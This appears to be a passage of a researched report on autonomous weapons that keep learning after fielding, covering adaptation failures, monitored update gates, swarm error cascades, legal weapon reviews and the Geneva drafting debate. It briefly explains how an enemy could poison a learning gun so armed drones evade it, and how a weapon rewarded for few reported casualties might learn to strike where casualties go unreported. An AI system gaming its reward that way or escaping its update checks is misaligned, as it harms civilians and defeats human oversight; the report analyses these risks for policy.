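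Continued adaptation over long use creates a similar risk. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, compared methods on long streams of pictures in which one kind of damage gradually replaced another. On the easiest streams, a frozen model, which never adapted, got 34 per cent right. The best adapting method got 51 per cent right, but four others did worse than the frozen model, one scoring under 2 per cent.

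Both teams found partial remedies. Lim and colleagues reset some of the model's layers to their original parameters when its answers are unusually concentrated in a few categories. Amar and Lindenbaum rebalance the model's recent labels so that, by default, each category has a roughly equal share.

Aiming for equal shares would be dangerous in a weapon. In a quiet week, everything over the depot may be a bird, and rebalancing would push the software towards labelling some of them "attack drone". Amar and Lindenbaum warn that an equal target can worsen performance when the true mix is uneven. Resets are safer in this respect, but they also have to work without true labels, so, as Lim and colleagues acknowledge, the software cannot distinguish a collapsing model from a real run of similar objects.

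An enemy can also supply misleading examples on purpose, which researchers call data poisoning. Suppose the gun's software labels every drone that passes without attacking as harmless. An enemy could send unarmed drones of one shape until the attack score for that shape falls below the firing threshold, and then send armed drones of the same shape. Poisoned data also affects later decisions, whereas an ordinary decoy misleads a system only while it is in view. Off-board retraining has the same weakness, but people have a chance to inspect the data and compare the new version with the old one before any weapon uses it.

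### Copies that diverge

Two identical drones that learn in use will receive different data and come to behave differently. When Amar and Lindenbaum ran EATA, a method that selects which pictures to learn from, eight times at a large step size, four of the runs collapsed. These were laboratory runs, not a fleet, but they suggest that a commander with eight such drones could have four good ones and four useless ones, with no outward sign of which were which.

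Copies of a learning system should sometimes learn different things. In a forest test, Husky could drive over low branches and learned to take a short cut through the trees. Spot's legs got stuck in the branches, so it learned to go around on gravel. But if robots share what they learn, a lesson that is right for one may be wrong for another. *FLINT* (2026), another study of robot terrain learning, gives the example of a robot that labels brush as passable because it can crush it, when a smaller robot could not pass.

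When copies of a system learn different things, the whole fleet is less likely to fail at once, which Scharre worried could happen with shared software. But testing one copy then provides little information about the others.

### A US Navy framework for checking updates

Engineers at the Naval Air Warfare Center in Lakehurst have tried to build checks into the learning process. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype intended for automatic deck tracking on aircraft carriers and amphibious assault ships.

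Several small neural networks classify each picture. A manager program combines their answers using trust scores, such as the gap between the top two categories or the picture's distance from the nearest training example. A separate network redraws each picture, doing well on familiar kinds and badly on unfamiliar ones, so a large error signals distribution shift. A monitor compares the trust scores with the system's requirements and retests the networks on stored examples to detect forgetting. It can alert users, start retraining or shut the system down.

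Each network has a reserve set of parameters and an active set that continues to learn. The active set replaces the reserve set only if it meets the safety and performance standards and the reserve set fails them (or, in one setting, performs worse than the active set). A human supervisor must also approve the change, unless someone has turned that requirement off. The same system can therefore do gated learning when approval is required and bounded learning when it is not.

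The tests used small grey pictures of digits. One network, trained on 80 digits rotated by up to 10 degrees, classified every test digit correctly at 10 to 20 degrees but only 22 per cent at 90 to 120 degrees. The team then trained the whole system on rotations of up to 20 degrees and let it adapt as the digits kept turning. Retraining made no significant difference when the digits turned by 10 degrees at each step, which the team calls quick change. On data the team calls slowly changing, retraining kept accuracy higher and extended the system's useful range well beyond its original training. But those steps ranged from 5 to 20 degrees, which includes the 10-degree steps of the quick test, so speed alone may not explain the difference.

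Goodman and colleagues point out that nobody can directly measure accuracy on live data, so the monitor must rely on trust scores. These scores tracked accuracy in the tests, but some of them come from the same kind of calculation that produced the cargo drone's 0.94. The team left experiments on predicting and certifying future performance for later, and describes no trial in which a person reviewed an update. The results support the idea of a monitored learning system but give little evidence of how it would perform on a carrier deck.

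### Continual Field-Adaptive Models

*Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (Singh, Pancholi and colleagues, September 2026) describes a different approach to forgetting, which keeps all the trained networks frozen and stores new experience in a separate memory. Most of the authors work for a company, Skylark Labs, and the others are at Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley. Each memory record, which they call a competence capsule, links a situation to a movement and to the 3D positions of the objects involved. When the robot meets a similar situation, software shifts and rotates the stored movement to fit. This still counts as learning in use, because the robot's stored experience changes.

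People install the first capsules by demonstrating each task. After that, the robot normally adds another when the frozen model has low confidence, the situation lies near the edge of what an existing capsule covers, and the movement succeeds. No person labels the movement as a success. Instead, the robot checks whether measurements from its onboard sensors, such as contact, force, stability and how closely it followed the planned path, are within tolerances taken from the original demonstration.

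A "verified success" therefore means that the robot carried out the movement properly, but not that the movement was the right thing to do. A similar check on the depot gun might confirm that the shot hit and the target fell, and every destroyed cargo drone would then count as a success. Singh and colleagues do not propose this use and write that their results do not imply autonomous weapon selection or engagement.

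They tested a robot arm, a robot dog, a humanoid, a quadcopter and an off-road vehicle on ten missions, which included sweeping for bombs with a metal detector, cutting a wire to make a device safe and surveying blast damage. For the learning stage, they varied the viewpoint, lighting, and position and orientation of objects, and partly hid some objects from view. They reported the results in three ways:

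| Measure | Before learning in use (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on individual skills | 74.0 | 87.9 | 13.9 |
| Accuracy on ten missions | 70.3 | 80.5 | 10.2 |
| Success on tasks, average of five robots | 65.8 | 68.0 | 2.2 |

The paper's abstract gives only the 13.9 figure. A task combines two to four skills, so better skills should normally raise task success by even more than that. Singh and colleagues explain that the three measures use different units and cannot be combined, but the smallest gain is probably the best guide for anyone who needs whole tasks completed.

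LoRA, a common retraining method that trains a small set of added parameters, lowered one rival model's average task success from 56.1 to 50.5 per cent over the same learning stage. The team also measured forgetting over a sequence of five simulated environments. After learning new environments, the capsule system's success in earlier ones fell by an average of 0.5 percentage points, compared with 11.4 for LoRA.

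It is unknown whether physical robots retain their skills equally well. Singh and colleagues write that they did not re-evaluate the robots on the held-out trials after the learning stage, but they also describe the task results in the table as scores on those trials. They did not measure how often the sensors register a failed movement as successful, and they warn that the robot can keep reusing a wrong capsule. They also do not report how long it takes to store a capsule, or whether the planning model ran on board the quadcopter and robot dog. The study did not test longer deployments, wholly unfamiliar tasks or attempts to mislead the robots. Still, a capsule is a separate record that a person can inspect or delete, which is much harder with a change spread over millions of parameters.

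### Simple rules in a large group

Groups can behave in unplanned ways even if every model is frozen. The drones in the earlier example converged on a farm shed because each accepted a lower score for "tank" near a neighbour's report. Whether a false report dies out or spreads depends largely on two numbers. Let k be the number of drones that receive each report, and q the chance that a report causes any one of them to make a new false report. Each false report then leads to an average of R = k × q more. In a large group, the expected total from one false report is

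1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R), if R is less than 1

If four drones receive each report and q is 0.2, R is 0.8 and one false report grows to five on average. If the drones fly closer together, with the same software, and six receive each report, R rises to 1.2, the sum no longer has a limit, and one mistake can spread through the whole group.

Testing each drone alone would not reveal this. A lone drone receives no reports, so the test measures only how often it starts a false alarm. Testers could send it artificial reports to estimate q, but k depends on formation, terrain and radio range. A trial with five drones would not reveal the problem either, because no drone would have more than four neighbours.

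The rule also spreads true reports, which is why a designer might want it. Drones that share sightings could find a tank under a net that a single drone would miss. Removing the link between the drones would remove both this benefit and the danger.

### Opponents that react to each other

In the simulation by Grekhov and colleagues, the jammer counted how often the drone's radio switched from each channel to every other one, and used the counts to predict its next channel. The radio's software received a reward for transmitting successfully and a small bonus for varying its channels. It learned to choose channels almost uniformly at random, which made the jammer's predictions useless.

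The researchers had hoped for this result, so it is not emergent behaviour in the strict sense, but it shows how one side's behaviour can develop in response to the other's. It is less clear that learning was needed. A radio choosing at random among 16 channels would avoid a jammer on a single channel 93.75 per cent of the time, so a good random number generator might have done about as well.

A jammer that changes its methods is harder to counter, but Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2025), in *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning*, found that a learning transmitter and receiver could sustain high data rates as jamming policies changed.

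Opposing systems can also drive each other towards a result that neither side wants. Suppose two armies each have software that keeps 10 per cent more interceptor drones in the air than it counts on the other side. In a test against a fixed group of ten drones, either system launches eleven and stops. When the two systems face each other, each responds to the other's increase, and after ten moves from a starting point of ten, one side needs about 26. Neither system learns and both follow their rules correctly, but the build-up continues until somebody intervenes or runs out of drones.

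### What simulation can find

Simulation is the most practical way to look for such effects before fielding, because a computer can run thousands of missions with different formations, radio delays and numbers of drones. If testers varied the spacing in the tank example, they would probably find the point where false reports start to spread. They could also run the two interceptor systems against each other and see the build-up within minutes.

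A simulation that finds no failure is weaker evidence. If 1,000 independent simulated missions produce no runaway false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, because the standard 95 per cent confidence limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. That limit applies only to the simulated conditions. Grekhov and colleagues' jammer, for example, predicts each hop from the current channel alone, so their results do not cover the radio's performance against a jammer that looks for longer patterns.

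Learning in use adds many more cases to test. Ten drones running the same frozen model form only one combination. If each drone could have learned any one of three behaviours, there would be 3^10, or 59,049, possible combinations, and the one that flies might not exist until the morning of the mission. There is also little field experience to check the simulations against, since Ukrainian swarming had not gone beyond small-scale experiments by early 2025.

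## Deciding whether to freeze, gate or allow learning

If nobody can test the version of a weapon that will fly, a force can refuse to fly it. The argument for barring unreviewed change has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A force may lawfully use a weapon only if its commander can foresee the weapon's effects.
2. That foresight comes from tests of a particular version.
3. Learning in use produces a version that nobody has tested.
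4. So a person must evaluate each new version before anyone uses it.

All three premises are roughly true, but each needs a qualification, and the qualifications leave room for some kinds of learning.

### How much foresight the law requires

International humanitarian law prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning weapons that users cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) applies this rule to learning. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't choose exactly what it will strike or when. The ICRC therefore wants the commander to assess beforehand every strike the weapon could make, throughout the area and period in which it is active, and to allow for reasonably foreseeable changes.

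The ICRC considers using a weapon "tantamount to blind firing" if its users cannot understand, predict or explain its output. It is more concerned when machine learning can change how a weapon functions after an attack has begun, because the commander's assessment may then no longer apply. It also concludes that complex swarms with emergent behaviour would probably be indiscriminate by nature, because a commander could hardly anticipate their effects.

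The law can't demand certainty about a weapon's effects, however. In its 2019 study, the ICRC distinguished between knowing how a weapon works and knowing what effects it will have. A landmine simply explodes under anything above a certain weight, but the soldier who lays it doesn't know who will step on it. The user of an anti-radar loitering weapon knows what kind of signal it will attack, but not which radar, or who will be nearby. All autonomous weapons have some of this unpredictability, including those that never learn. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) therefore ask for "reasonable certainty" about a weapon's effects.

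Some scholars argue that a weapon that is both unpredictable and inscrutable is unlawful because people cannot meaningfully control it. Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, replies that the law might not set any minimum for human control. Hua prefers the legal scholar Alan Schuller's test of whether the weapon can reasonably be predicted to comply with the law. Under this test, a commander need not know which path a learning drone will take between two hills, as long as the drone can be relied on not to make an unlawful attack. Hua and the ICRC both require foresight but disagree about what the commander must foresee.

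The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, but it does not propose to ban learning as such. A frozen neural network could also fall under the ban, because its developers may be unable to explain why it labelled a tractor as a tank. A weapon that learned only how to navigate might fall outside it, since the ICRC does not consider a weapon autonomous just because it navigates autonomously.

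### Tests of a version and tests of a limit

Tests of a particular version also predict its behaviour less well than the second premise suggests. The ICRC points out that testers cannot try every input, or even know what share of the possible outputs they have seen. Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) note in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* that even a slight distribution shift often hurts a trained system's performance. Test results can therefore go out of date even for a frozen version.

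Foresight can also come from limits on how people use the weapon. Boulanin and colleagues describe controls on the weapon itself, such as its target types, area and duration, as well as measures to keep civilians away and supervision by people who can intervene. These controls do not depend on which version of a model the weapon carries. Suppose a fixed piece of software checks every output of a learning model before the weapon acts on it:

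action = g( f(x, θ) )

Here f is the learning model, with inputs x and parameters θ, and g blocks any action outside the approved limits. If every action that g lets through is acceptable, the values of θ do not affect safety, and testers only have to show that g works. For example, g might restrict a drone's radio to 16 approved channels and a maximum power. Then, however badly the model learns, the radio cannot transmit on an ambulance service's frequency, and the worst result is a lost link.

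The same approach is much weaker for a model that recognises targets. The fixed software can check the drone's position, the time and the number of shots, because it gets these from other instruments. To check whether the object in the picture is a tank, it would need a second recogniser, which could also be wrong. Limits can therefore replace tests of each version only if something other than the learning model can detect the bad outcome. For example, a limit on the range of the gun at the ammunition depot would not have protected the cargo drones, because they were flying to the depot. A limit of three shots would have saved some of them, but only after the gun had shot down three.

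Strictly limiting the area where a drone can strike can make even recognition errors tolerable, if nobody but the enemy is there. A drone that mistakes a rock for a tank in an empty desert only wastes a warhead. But the area has to stay clear of other people until the drone strikes, and a family fleeing along a desert track could enter it before then.

### Whether a small change voids earlier tests

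Strictly, any change to the parameters creates a new version, but the weapon's decisions are what matter in a test. In the depot example, one round of learning from the gun's own guess raised the attack-drone share it gave a cargo drone from 0.936 to 0.942. If the gun fires at anything above 0.9, it would shoot at the cargo drone with or without the update, but if its threshold is 0.94, it would shoot only after the update. The size of a parameter change is therefore a poor guide to its importance.

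How often the old and new versions disagree is a better one. Whenever the new version mislabels an object, either the old version mislabelled it too or the two versions disagree. It follows that

error rate of new version ≤ error rate of old version + rate of disagreement

Suppose the tested version mislabels 2 per cent of vehicles, and the new version labels 0.5 per cent of all vehicles differently. The new version then mislabels at most 2.5 per cent in the same conditions. Counting disagreements doesn't require true labels, so software could run this check on the day's footage.

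An average like this can hide serious errors. If ambulances make up 0.2 per cent of the vehicles, the new version could mislabel every one of them and still satisfy the limit. Testers would therefore need a separate set of pictures of ambulances and other things the weapon must not attack, and such pictures may be scarce. Small changes also add up. After 20 updates that each changed 0.5 per cent of the labels, as many as 10 per cent could differ from those of the version that people tested. Comparing each update with that version, and not just the previous one, would reveal the accumulated change.

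According to the ICRC, a state must review a weapon again when a modification alters its function or effects, including when learning affects how it selects or engages targets. A drone that learned to save battery power in cold weather would probably not need a new review. A gun that learned to aim further ahead of fast drones might need one, even if its targets stayed the same, because aiming is part of engagement. Some legal scholars would exempt such improvements unless they raise the risk of unlawful harm. That exemption would not cover a gun that learned to shoot closer to civilians.

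A force could also allow learning in one direction only, so that a recogniser may learn to hold fire more often but never less often. Civilians would then be safer from a bad update, but the soldiers whom the weapon protects might not be, because poisoned data could still teach the recogniser to hold fire when the weapon should shoot.

A weakness of the argument's conclusion is that it assumes evaluation by a person restores foresight. A reviewer who approves every version after a glance adds little except delay. The useful part of an evaluation is comparing the new version with agreed criteria on suitable data, and a computer can do much of that once people have set the criteria.

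### The case for learning without review

The main argument against freezing is that the enemy adapts. Camouflage, decoys and zebra stripes all made frozen models perform worse. A force that refuses an update can't rely on the performance it measured before fielding, because conditions have changed, and the old model may also mistake more civilian vehicles for military ones. A fair comparison is between the new version and the old version as it performs today.

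Delay can also kill, as it did at Dhahran, where corrected Patriot software arrived a day after the attack (although that delay came from delivery and not from a review). The trade-off between speed and care can be written as a rough inequality. Let T be the number of days a review takes and c the harm from each extra day with the old version. Let p be the chance that an update is seriously faulty, D the harm that a faulty update would do, and r the share of faulty updates that the review catches. The review prevents more harm than it causes if

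r × p × D > T × c

Suppose one update in 20 is faulty, a faulty update does 100 units of harm, and review catches 80 per cent of faulty updates. Review prevents an average of 0.8 × 0.05 × 100 = 4 units of harm per update. If each day of waiting does 2 units of harm, it is worth waiting up to two days for the review. If a new enemy tactic raises the harm from waiting to 8 units a day, the review has to finish within half a day. But if a faulty update did 10,000 units of harm, it would be worth waiting up to 50 days, even at 8 units a day.

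The numbers are invented, and p would be hard to estimate for a real weapon. The formula also adds together harm to different people. Waiting may endanger a force's own soldiers, while a faulty update may kill civilians, and the law doesn't allow a commander to excuse an indiscriminate attack by pointing to soldiers saved elsewhere. Still, the inequality shows why a weapon's recogniser can need a longer review period than a radio.

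Sometimes review is impossible. If jamming has cut a drone's link, the drone cannot receive a new version, however quickly engineers produce it.

Hua adds the humanitarian argument that future weapons might learn to minimise civilian harm, using more data than a person could take in. If they complied with the law better without human approval of each attack, a rule requiring that approval would lead to avoidable deaths. Hua also goes further than Schuller by arguing that if a system can optimise for a goal, its makers should have to aim for the most predictable compliance with the law they can achieve, not just a reasonable level of predictability. Hua cites AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself and soon far exceeded human players, as evidence of what learning by trial and error can do.

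### Replies to that case

AlphaGo Zero received an exact result after every game, and its early losses harmed nobody. A weapon gets no exact measure of civilian harm, because a drone's camera can show a burning car without revealing who was inside. A badly chosen reward can also produce strange behaviour. The ICRC describes a simulated six-legged robot that learned to flip over and walk on its elbows after engineers rewarded it for walking with as little contact as possible between its feet and the ground. A weapon rewarded for causing few reported civilian casualties might similarly learn to strike where casualties go unreported. Much of the benefit that Hua expects could also come from training the weapon before fielding rather than letting it learn in use.

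Off-board retraining answers much of the argument that systems must learn in the field to adapt. An update within days, like the Ukrainian camouflage patch, may be fast enough for new paint, which an enemy can't change during a flight. But it is far too slow for a jammer that changes its method every few seconds, and it can't reach a weapon that is out of contact.

The enemy's ability to adapt is also a reason for caution about learning. An earlier edition of the ICRC's position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), lists hacking, spoofing, deception and unforeseen interactions with enemy systems as reasons why autonomous weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime. Learning in use adds the risk of data poisoning.

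A cut link prevents people from reviewing an update, but also from correcting a wrong label or stopping a weapon that has learned something dangerous. The commander may have other choices, such as narrowing the drone's task before launch or using a different weapon. In the ICRC's view, the law may even require the commander to use a weapon that lets people intervene before a strike, if that is feasible.

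Learning in use also makes accidents harder to investigate. Fernández Llorca and colleagues, who studied civil liability for cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in education, list continuous learning among the features that make it hard to prove what caused harm. Investigators of a mistaken strike would need the parameters the weapon had when it fired. Saving a copy before each update would be enough for a gun, but a one-way attack drone destroys its memory on impact, so it would have to transmit the copy first.

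On balance, the arguments for adaptation mostly support faster updates. They support learning without review only where conditions change during a mission and the system gets quick, reliable feedback. So far, the measured gains from learning in use come mainly from navigation and communications, where both are often true.

### Medical devices: changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has faced a similar problem with medical software. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged. A manufacturer that wants to change the device later generally has to apply again. In 2022 Congress authorised an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with its original application and can later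 make the changes described in it without applying again, provided the device remains safe and effective.

FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the planned changes, assess their effects, and set out how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them.

One example is Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026) describes how the developers updated the program under such a plan. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of people without the disease it clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the final test set. The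 developers also compared the two versions on subgroups of patients to confirm that the update had not made the program worse for any of them.

This is closest to gated learning. The FDA approves the rules in advance, the manufacturer tests each new version against them, and the software stays fixed between updates, so this is not a precedent for letting a device change its own parameters while treating patients. *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on overseeing medical AI after it goes on sale, reports that manufacturers generally lock their models after authorisation and that even a change within a pre-authorised plan needs controlled validation.

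Few manufacturers use the plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4 per cent) had an approved plan, and the researchers could not identify what was holding manufacturers back. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026), on European law, suggests that plans are limited because they cover only changes the manufacturer can anticipate when it applies. It adds that the paperwork and cost of a new assessment often lead manufacturers to sell devices with static models.

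Regulators are nevertheless extending the idea. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists final guidance on change plans for medical devices among the FDA's priorities for 2026. The EU's AI Act already exempts changes from a new assessment if the provider defined them in the initial assessment, although *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be. A proposed reform would add change plans to the EU's rules on medical devices.

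A military version could match the level of review to the kind of change. An update that adds new pictures of a tank the weapon may already attack could go through a short, agreed set of tests. A new target type, a new sensor or a lower firing threshold would need a full review. The kind of update needed is often easier to foresee than the enemy tactic that prompts it.

It is hard to notice when software gradually loses accuracy, even in medicine, where doctors can often establish later what was wrong with a patient and patients don't try to fool the software. Armed forces lack these advantages. According to *AEGIS*, the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture such a decline, because it is not a reportable event. A military system that recorded only accidents would have the same gap.

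### Aviation: learned and learning systems

Aviation regulators distinguish between fixed models and models that are still learning. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the US Federal Aviation Administration calls the first kind "learned" AI and the second "learning" AI, and treats them as separate problems for safety assurance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency limited its first guidance on machine learning to models that developers freeze before approval.

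This is a cautious starting point, and aviation has some of the strictest safety standards for automation. The ICRC noted in 2019 that the methods behind those standards, which work for autopilots, did not yet extend to more complex systems such as self-driving cars. A recogniser over a battlefield is more like the car, because its environment varies much more than an autopilot's. So neither aviation nor medicine offers much experience with bounded learning in a system where errors can kill.

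### A decision table

The table applies these considerations to six functions. "True labels" means reliable feedback about whether an output was right. The last column gives a starting point that could change with better evidence about a particular system.

| Function | Likely harm from an error | Can people reverse it? | True labels in the field | Time for review | Starting choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
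| Choosing radio channels | Lost link | Usually, by returning to a fixed pattern | Yes, within seconds | None during a mission | Bounded learning |
| Planning a route over rough ground | Stuck or lost vehicle | Often, if it can back out | Yes for terrain, rarely for civilians | Hours between missions | Bounded learning within a fixed area |
| Labelling vehicles on an operator's screen | Misleading advice | Yes, until the operator acts | Some, from later inspection | Hours to days | Gated learning |
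| Labelling vehicles for automatic attack | Unintended engagement | No | Seldom | Hours to days | Frozen in use, with gated updates |
| Steering a drone's final approach | Strike on a neighbouring object | No | Some, from video of the impact | Days | Frozen in use, with gated updates |
| Recognising people for automatic attack | Death of a civilian or a surrendering soldier | No | Almost never | As long as necessary | No learning in use, and freezing is not enough |

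The columns are not equally important. If an error could directly cause an unintended engagement, lack of time is not a good reason to skip review. If the error is tolerable but the system gets no true labels, learning in use is still a poor choice because nobody can tell whether the system is improving. Bounded learning makes most sense when errors are tolerable, feedback is reliable, review would come too late and a separate device can enforce the limits.

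An armed ground vehicle might learn which terrain it can cross. Its motors give quick feedback about mud and gravel, and a person can check what it has learned when it returns, but the motors can't detect whether a track leads past a school. The route also affects who might be exposed to the weapon, and a commander has to assess possible strikes over the whole area where the vehicle is active. A reasonable choice would let the vehicle adjust its terrain scores during a mission while the boundary of its area and the map of protected sites stay frozen. Between missions, when there is time, engineers could review the new scores before keeping them, which would turn bounded learning into gated learning.

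Changing channel to avoid jamming is the best candidate for bounded learning. A radio can detect almost at once whether a message got through, and no human reviewer could keep up with the jammer. The radio would learn within fixed limits on frequency and power, so that it doesn't disrupt friendly forces or emergency services. Engineers should first check whether random channel-hopping works as well, because it needs no learning and is easier to test. Other responses to jamming need stricter treatment. If the drone loses its link, a frozen rule should determine whether it returns, lands or continues. If the weapon can respond by attacking the jammer, it is selecting a target, and the radio's permission to learn should not cover that choice.

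Recognising people as targets fails almost every test in the table. The ICRC points out that a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one raising it to fire. A person can also change from a lawful target to a protected one within seconds. After a strike, a weapon has no reliable way to find out whether the person was surrendering, so it cannot learn from the mistake. Quick off-board retraining can add pictures of a new uniform, but it doesn't solve the difficult part, which is judging what somebody intends.

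A frozen model has the same defect, so the table goes further than freezing. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which these weapons would not pose a significant risk of violating the law. But gated updates could be acceptable for software that only highlights people on an operator's screen, if the operator has enough time to look for raised hands that the software missed.

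## What international law and the Geneva talks say about weapons that change

No treaty rule deals specifically with weapons that keep learning after fielding. The closest existing rule, a duty to check new weapons before using them, dates from 1977. Since 2024, government experts in Geneva have been drafting rules for autonomous weapons, and one draft clause directly concerns learning.

### The duty to review new weapons

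Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The article prescribes no method and creates no international inspector, so each state reviews its own weapons. Typically, military lawyers examine the design, the intended use and the test results. The state can keep the findings secret.

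The phrase "some or all" matters for weapons that learn because it lets reviewers approve a weapon with conditions. They might approve a loitering drone for use at sea but not over towns, or approve it only with learning switched off.

More than 170 states, including Russia, China, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, are parties to the protocol and so have this duty. The United States, Israel and Turkey are not parties, and lawyers disagree about whether customary law, which grows out of consistent state practice, gives them a similar duty. The United States nevertheless reviews weapons under its own policy. Ukraine's delegate said in Geneva in September 2026 that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures while some inside it have none, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

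Article 36 covers "new" weapons and does not mention updates. Lawyers therefore treat a sufficiently modified weapon as new, under tests such as the ICRC's, which depends on whether the weapon's function or effects have changed. Under that test, changing only the score at which a drone attacks can call for a new review, while adding thousands of lines of code to its battery display does not.

### Reviewing a weapon that has no stable version

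Lawyers who clear version 14 of a drone's model rely on tests of that version. After off-board retraining, they can examine version 15 before anyone loads it. If the model learns in use, they can't examine each new version before the weapon uses it. If the gun at the ammunition depot updated its model after every shot and fired 40 times in a day, it would have fired with 40 different versions, and the lawyers would have examined only the first.

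A state could repeat its review whenever an update meets set triggers. If engineers issue an update every two days and a full review takes ten days, one review team could clear only three of the 15 updates issued in 30 days. The team could instead reserve full reviews for major changes, such as a new target type, and for updates that cross a numerical threshold, such as labelling more than 1 per cent of vehicles differently from the last version the lawyers cleared.

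This suits off-board retraining. But if a weapon learns during a mission, a trigger takes effect only after the weapon has changed, so the force also has to decide what happens next. The safest default is probably to return to the last reviewed version, so the weapon has to carry a copy of it.

Lawyers could also review the limits of the learning instead of each result. For a frozen model, they have to establish that using the weapon is lawful with one set of model parameters, θ. For a learning model, the requirement becomes

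use is lawful with θ, for every θ that the learning can reach

As with testing, this is practical for a radio when fixed software limits it to approved channels, but not for a target recogniser. Reviewers could still clear a weapon that uses one if the recogniser's learning stays off.

A favourable review doesn't make every later attack lawful. Norway's delegate pointed out at the same session, according to a United Nations transcript, that the protocol's duty of constant care requires reassessment as circumstances change. A commander who learns that a weapon has started to misidentify tractors can't rely on the lawyers' earlier approval.

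Sometimes it is unclear which components belong to the weapon. The Geneva experts' final report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that in a network, the sensor that finds a target and the software that validates it may differ from one engagement to the next, so it may be impossible to determine the combination in advance. A component that is not itself a weapon might then need an Article 36 review because it can contribute to targeting. On that reading, new software for a microphone network like Ukraine's Zvook could count as a modification to someone else's weapon. Sari doubts that states clearly intended this.

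### The Geneva clause on learning

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so one state can block a decision. Their Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, or GGE on LAWS, had until 2026 to formulate elements of a possible instrument, which might or might not be a treaty. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised a working draft between rounds.

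The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its draft of 18 December 2025, lists measures through which states should ensure human judgement and control. One is to ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" change its own mission parameters without "human intervention". This also applies to changes that result from machine learning during operation. Under the preceding measure, people should set limits on, for example, the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements.

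A commander sets mission parameters before a mission, perhaps as a list of target types and a boundary on a map. These differ from model parameters, which are the millions of numbers inside the model. Read literally, the clause would let a drone change every one of those numbers in flight, as long as it kept to the list and the boundary.

Early in 2026, participants in the Geneva talks were concerned about the word "significantly" in the draft text, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* from Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation. The word implies that a weapon may change its own limits a little, and the draft does not say how much change is too much. Small changes could also accumulate, as they can with model updates. For example, 15 successive extensions of 5 per cent each would more than double a one-hour limit.

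One argument for a threshold is that, without one, a gust that carried a drone two metres over its boundary might count as a breach if the software then adjusted the boundary to match. A better rule would measure the total change from the value the commander set and specify a tolerance for each limit. A force might accept a 20-metre change to a boundary, for example, but no additional target types.

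### The final week of drafting

By the group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, the chair had reworded the clause. The automatic transcripts are only a guide to that debate, because the speech-recognition software sometimes turns "LAWS" into "loss". According to Israel and the United Arab Emirates, the chair's proposal would not let a weapon substantially modify its mission parameters unless a human executed or authorised the modification. The UAE did not mention machine learning in its summary, so the chair may already have removed that phrase.

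"Authorised" seems to leave more room than "human intervention", because a person can authorise a change in advance. Before launch, a commander might approve extending a drone's search area by up to 5 km if the first area turns out to be empty. This would be close to bounded learning. Belgium's delegate worried that the proposal, as worded, might let a weapon get approval from an employee of its manufacturer, so Belgium wanted the approval to come from a human operating the system.

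Israel wanted to replace the requirement for human approval with a ban on modifications that would violate international humanitarian law. Its delegate argued that lawful updates may occur within predefined legal and technical constraints without a person being involved at the time. Under the chair's proposal, a drone that halved its search area to avoid a refugee convoy would be making a substantial change without approval, even though the change protected civilians. Israel's wording would avoid this odd result.

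A ban on unlawful modifications adds little to existing law and gives a commander nothing to check before launch. A rule that let a weapon tighten its own limits, but required human approval to loosen them, would solve the refugee problem. Human Rights Watch (2026) was stricter and wanted the text to keep an assurance that only a human can change target and mission parameters.

Delegates also disagreed about whether the measures were mandatory. Israel, Australia and Canada treated them as tools a state might choose according to the circumstances. The ICRC replied that all of them were necessary, even if the details varied, and Pakistan warned against turning them into a menu. If the clause is optional, a state could let a weapon change its mission parameters and rely on some other safeguard.

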